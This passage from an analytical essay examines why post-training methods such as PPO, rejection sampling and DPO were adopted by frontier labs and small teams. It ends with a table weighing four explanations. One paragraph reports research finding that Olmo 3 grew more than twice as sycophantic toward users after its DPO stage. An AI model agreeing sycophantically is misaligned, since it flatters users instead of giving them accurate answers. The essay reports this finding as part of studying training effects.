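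OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have kept using RLHF with a reward model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the leading models trained this way, but neither company names the algorithms behind its current models.

PPO took a lot of work at this scale, as Castricato described to Interconnects. His team at CarperAI, which built TRLX, used about 100 GPUs to train models of 70 to 100 billion parameters with PPO. They had to train the value model separately before starting, and they never found an efficient way to copy the constantly changing weights into the software that generated answers. At one point, about 80% of processing time went to CPU overhead while the GPUs sat idle.

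To get good results, he advised starting perhaps 300 runs and stopping about 99% of them after the first few updates. He guessed that OpenAI's advantage came from doing this well, but said he didn't know whether OpenAI still used PPO. Few companies could afford to work this way.

Labs may also have used PPO out of habit. Castricato thought OpenAI and Anthropic were committed to it because it had worked so well for robotics and games, and because people who had used it at OpenAI took it with them to Anthropic. DiMaggio and Powell call a similar process normative isomorphism. But the labs could also have compared PPO with DPO privately and found PPO better, which outsiders can't check.

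### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, which Meta used for the early versions of Llama 2, is among the simplest ways to use a reward model. If the model writes four answers to the moon prompt and the reward model scores them 3, 2, 2 and 1, SFT trains the model on only the first. Sampling more answers improves the odds of finding a good one. If one answer in ten is good, a batch of 10 contains at least one good answer 65% of the time, and a batch of 30 does 96% of the time.

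Both the ease view and the cost view predict wide use, since the method needs no new loss function and the developer has to generate the extra answers only during training. If tutorials drove adoption, it should also have been one of the most heavily taught methods.

Rejection sampling was widely used but received little attention. *Llama 2* describes sampling answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and training the smaller models on the best ones, so one compute-intensive step served the whole family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists rejection sampling between SFT and DPO in Meta's recipe, yet people remember Llama 3 as a DPO model. DeepSeek also used it between stages of R1's training. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) credits rejection sampling with a key role in aligning Llama 2 and Llama 3.

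Its many names may partly explain its low profile. That paper calls it expert iteration or iterative fine-tuning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls it RAFT and distinguishes it from the closely related STaR, which restarts from the original model in every round. The technique also doesn't need its own trainer in a library, because SFT does the training. Someone counting tutorials, tags or library methods would therefore hardly notice it.

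Lambert writes that the method's details, such as which prompts to use, are not well documented. Developers evidently worked them out for themselves, which is easier for Meta than for a small company. The method's simplicity may therefore have helped small teams less than it seems.

### DPO in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 DPO was usually one stage among several. Lambert gives four examples:

- SmolLM 3 (July 2025) used it on reasoning traces after SFT. Hugging Face chose a close variant, anchored preference optimization.
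- Olmo 3 (November 2025) also used it on reasoning traces after SFT.
- Liquid AI's LFM2 (November 2025) used DPO with SimPO's idea of dividing by length, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) combined DPO in a single stage with a loss that, like KTO's, learns from answers marked good or bad.

The variants did have an influence, because developers added individual ideas from them to DPO. This took less effort than replacing a method that already worked.

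The purpose of DPO also changed. Earlier work had mainly used preference training to match human preferences, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes it as a way to gain capabilities beyond what SFT can provide. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, illustrate why this works with a model that learned from the difference between two sets of answers, neither of which was good enough to imitate. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that solved 76.0% of a set of school math problems. SFT on answers from a slightly weaker model lowered its score to 70.3%, and SFT on answers from a much weaker one lowered it to 46.4%. DPO with the slightly weaker model's answers as chosen and the much weaker model's as rejected raised the original score to 81.5%.

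Developers also have a reason to use DPO other than simplicity. SFT and rejection sampling can only imitate good answers, so they stop helping when a developer has no better answers to offer. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A pair for Olmo 3 could simply be one answer from a large Qwen model and one from a tiny one, with no judge to compare them.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically after the DPO stage, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo this. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophancy than training only on the large-against-tiny pairs. As with refusals, the data affected the outcome even when the loss was the same. The result came out months after Olmo 3, so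 it is not evidence of what the model's developers knew.

DPO was not easy at this scale either. Geng and Lambert recall that Olmo 3 models began introducing themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and they list several software settings among their fixes for a failing training run. They also recall that one SFT model scored worse than another before DPO but far better after it. An academic comparison of DPO with SimPO from one starting model can't show how the choice of starting model affects the result.

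Lambert doubts that DPO leads to the best possible model, but thinks it works especially well in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models. It may add less in cleaner recipes.

### Small teams and frontier labs

Ease seems to matter more for small teams, because it can decide whether they use a method at all. Castricato told Interconnects that PPO "just doesn't make sense for like random hackers", while people could run DPO on gaming GPUs. A frontier lab can hire the people and buy the hardware that a hard method needs, so it can weigh the difficulty against better results.

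Llama 3 shows that complexity can still decide which techniques a large company uses. Meta named data, scale and managing complexity as the three keys to building good models. It chose SFT, rejection sampling and DPO partly because reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale". For the same reason, it chose a standard model design over one that might have been more efficient. A company with thousands of GPUs has more to lose when a run fails. Ease of explanation probably matters only to small teams.

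The table compares the cases with the four explanations. "Too thin" means there is too little public evidence to judge, and "none" means no clear prediction follows from the explanation.

| Case | What happened | Ease | Cost and quality | Imitation | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Little used | Against | Fits | Fits | Too thin |
| KTO | Some use, perhaps more in private | Too thin | Too thin | Too thin | Too thin |
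| ORPO | Little used | Against | Fits | Partly against | Too thin |
| SimPO | Popular in research, little used elsewhere | Against | Against early scores, fits later ones | Partly against | Too thin |
| ILQL | Little used despite library support | Too thin | Too thin | Fits | None |
| GRPO before R1 | Little used for a year | Too thin | Against | Fits | None |
| Constitutional AI | AI feedback spread, written principles mostly did not | Partly against | Fits | Against | Against |
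| Safe RLHF | Data reused, algorithm rarely | Fits | Fits | Fits | Weakly against |
| Online reinforcement learning at frontier labs | Kept despite difficulty | Against | Fits, but the tests are private | None | Too thin |
| Rejection sampling | Used in prominent models, little publicized | Fits | Fits | Too thin | None |
| DPO in 2025 and 2026 | One stage among several | Fits | Fits | Too thin | Against |
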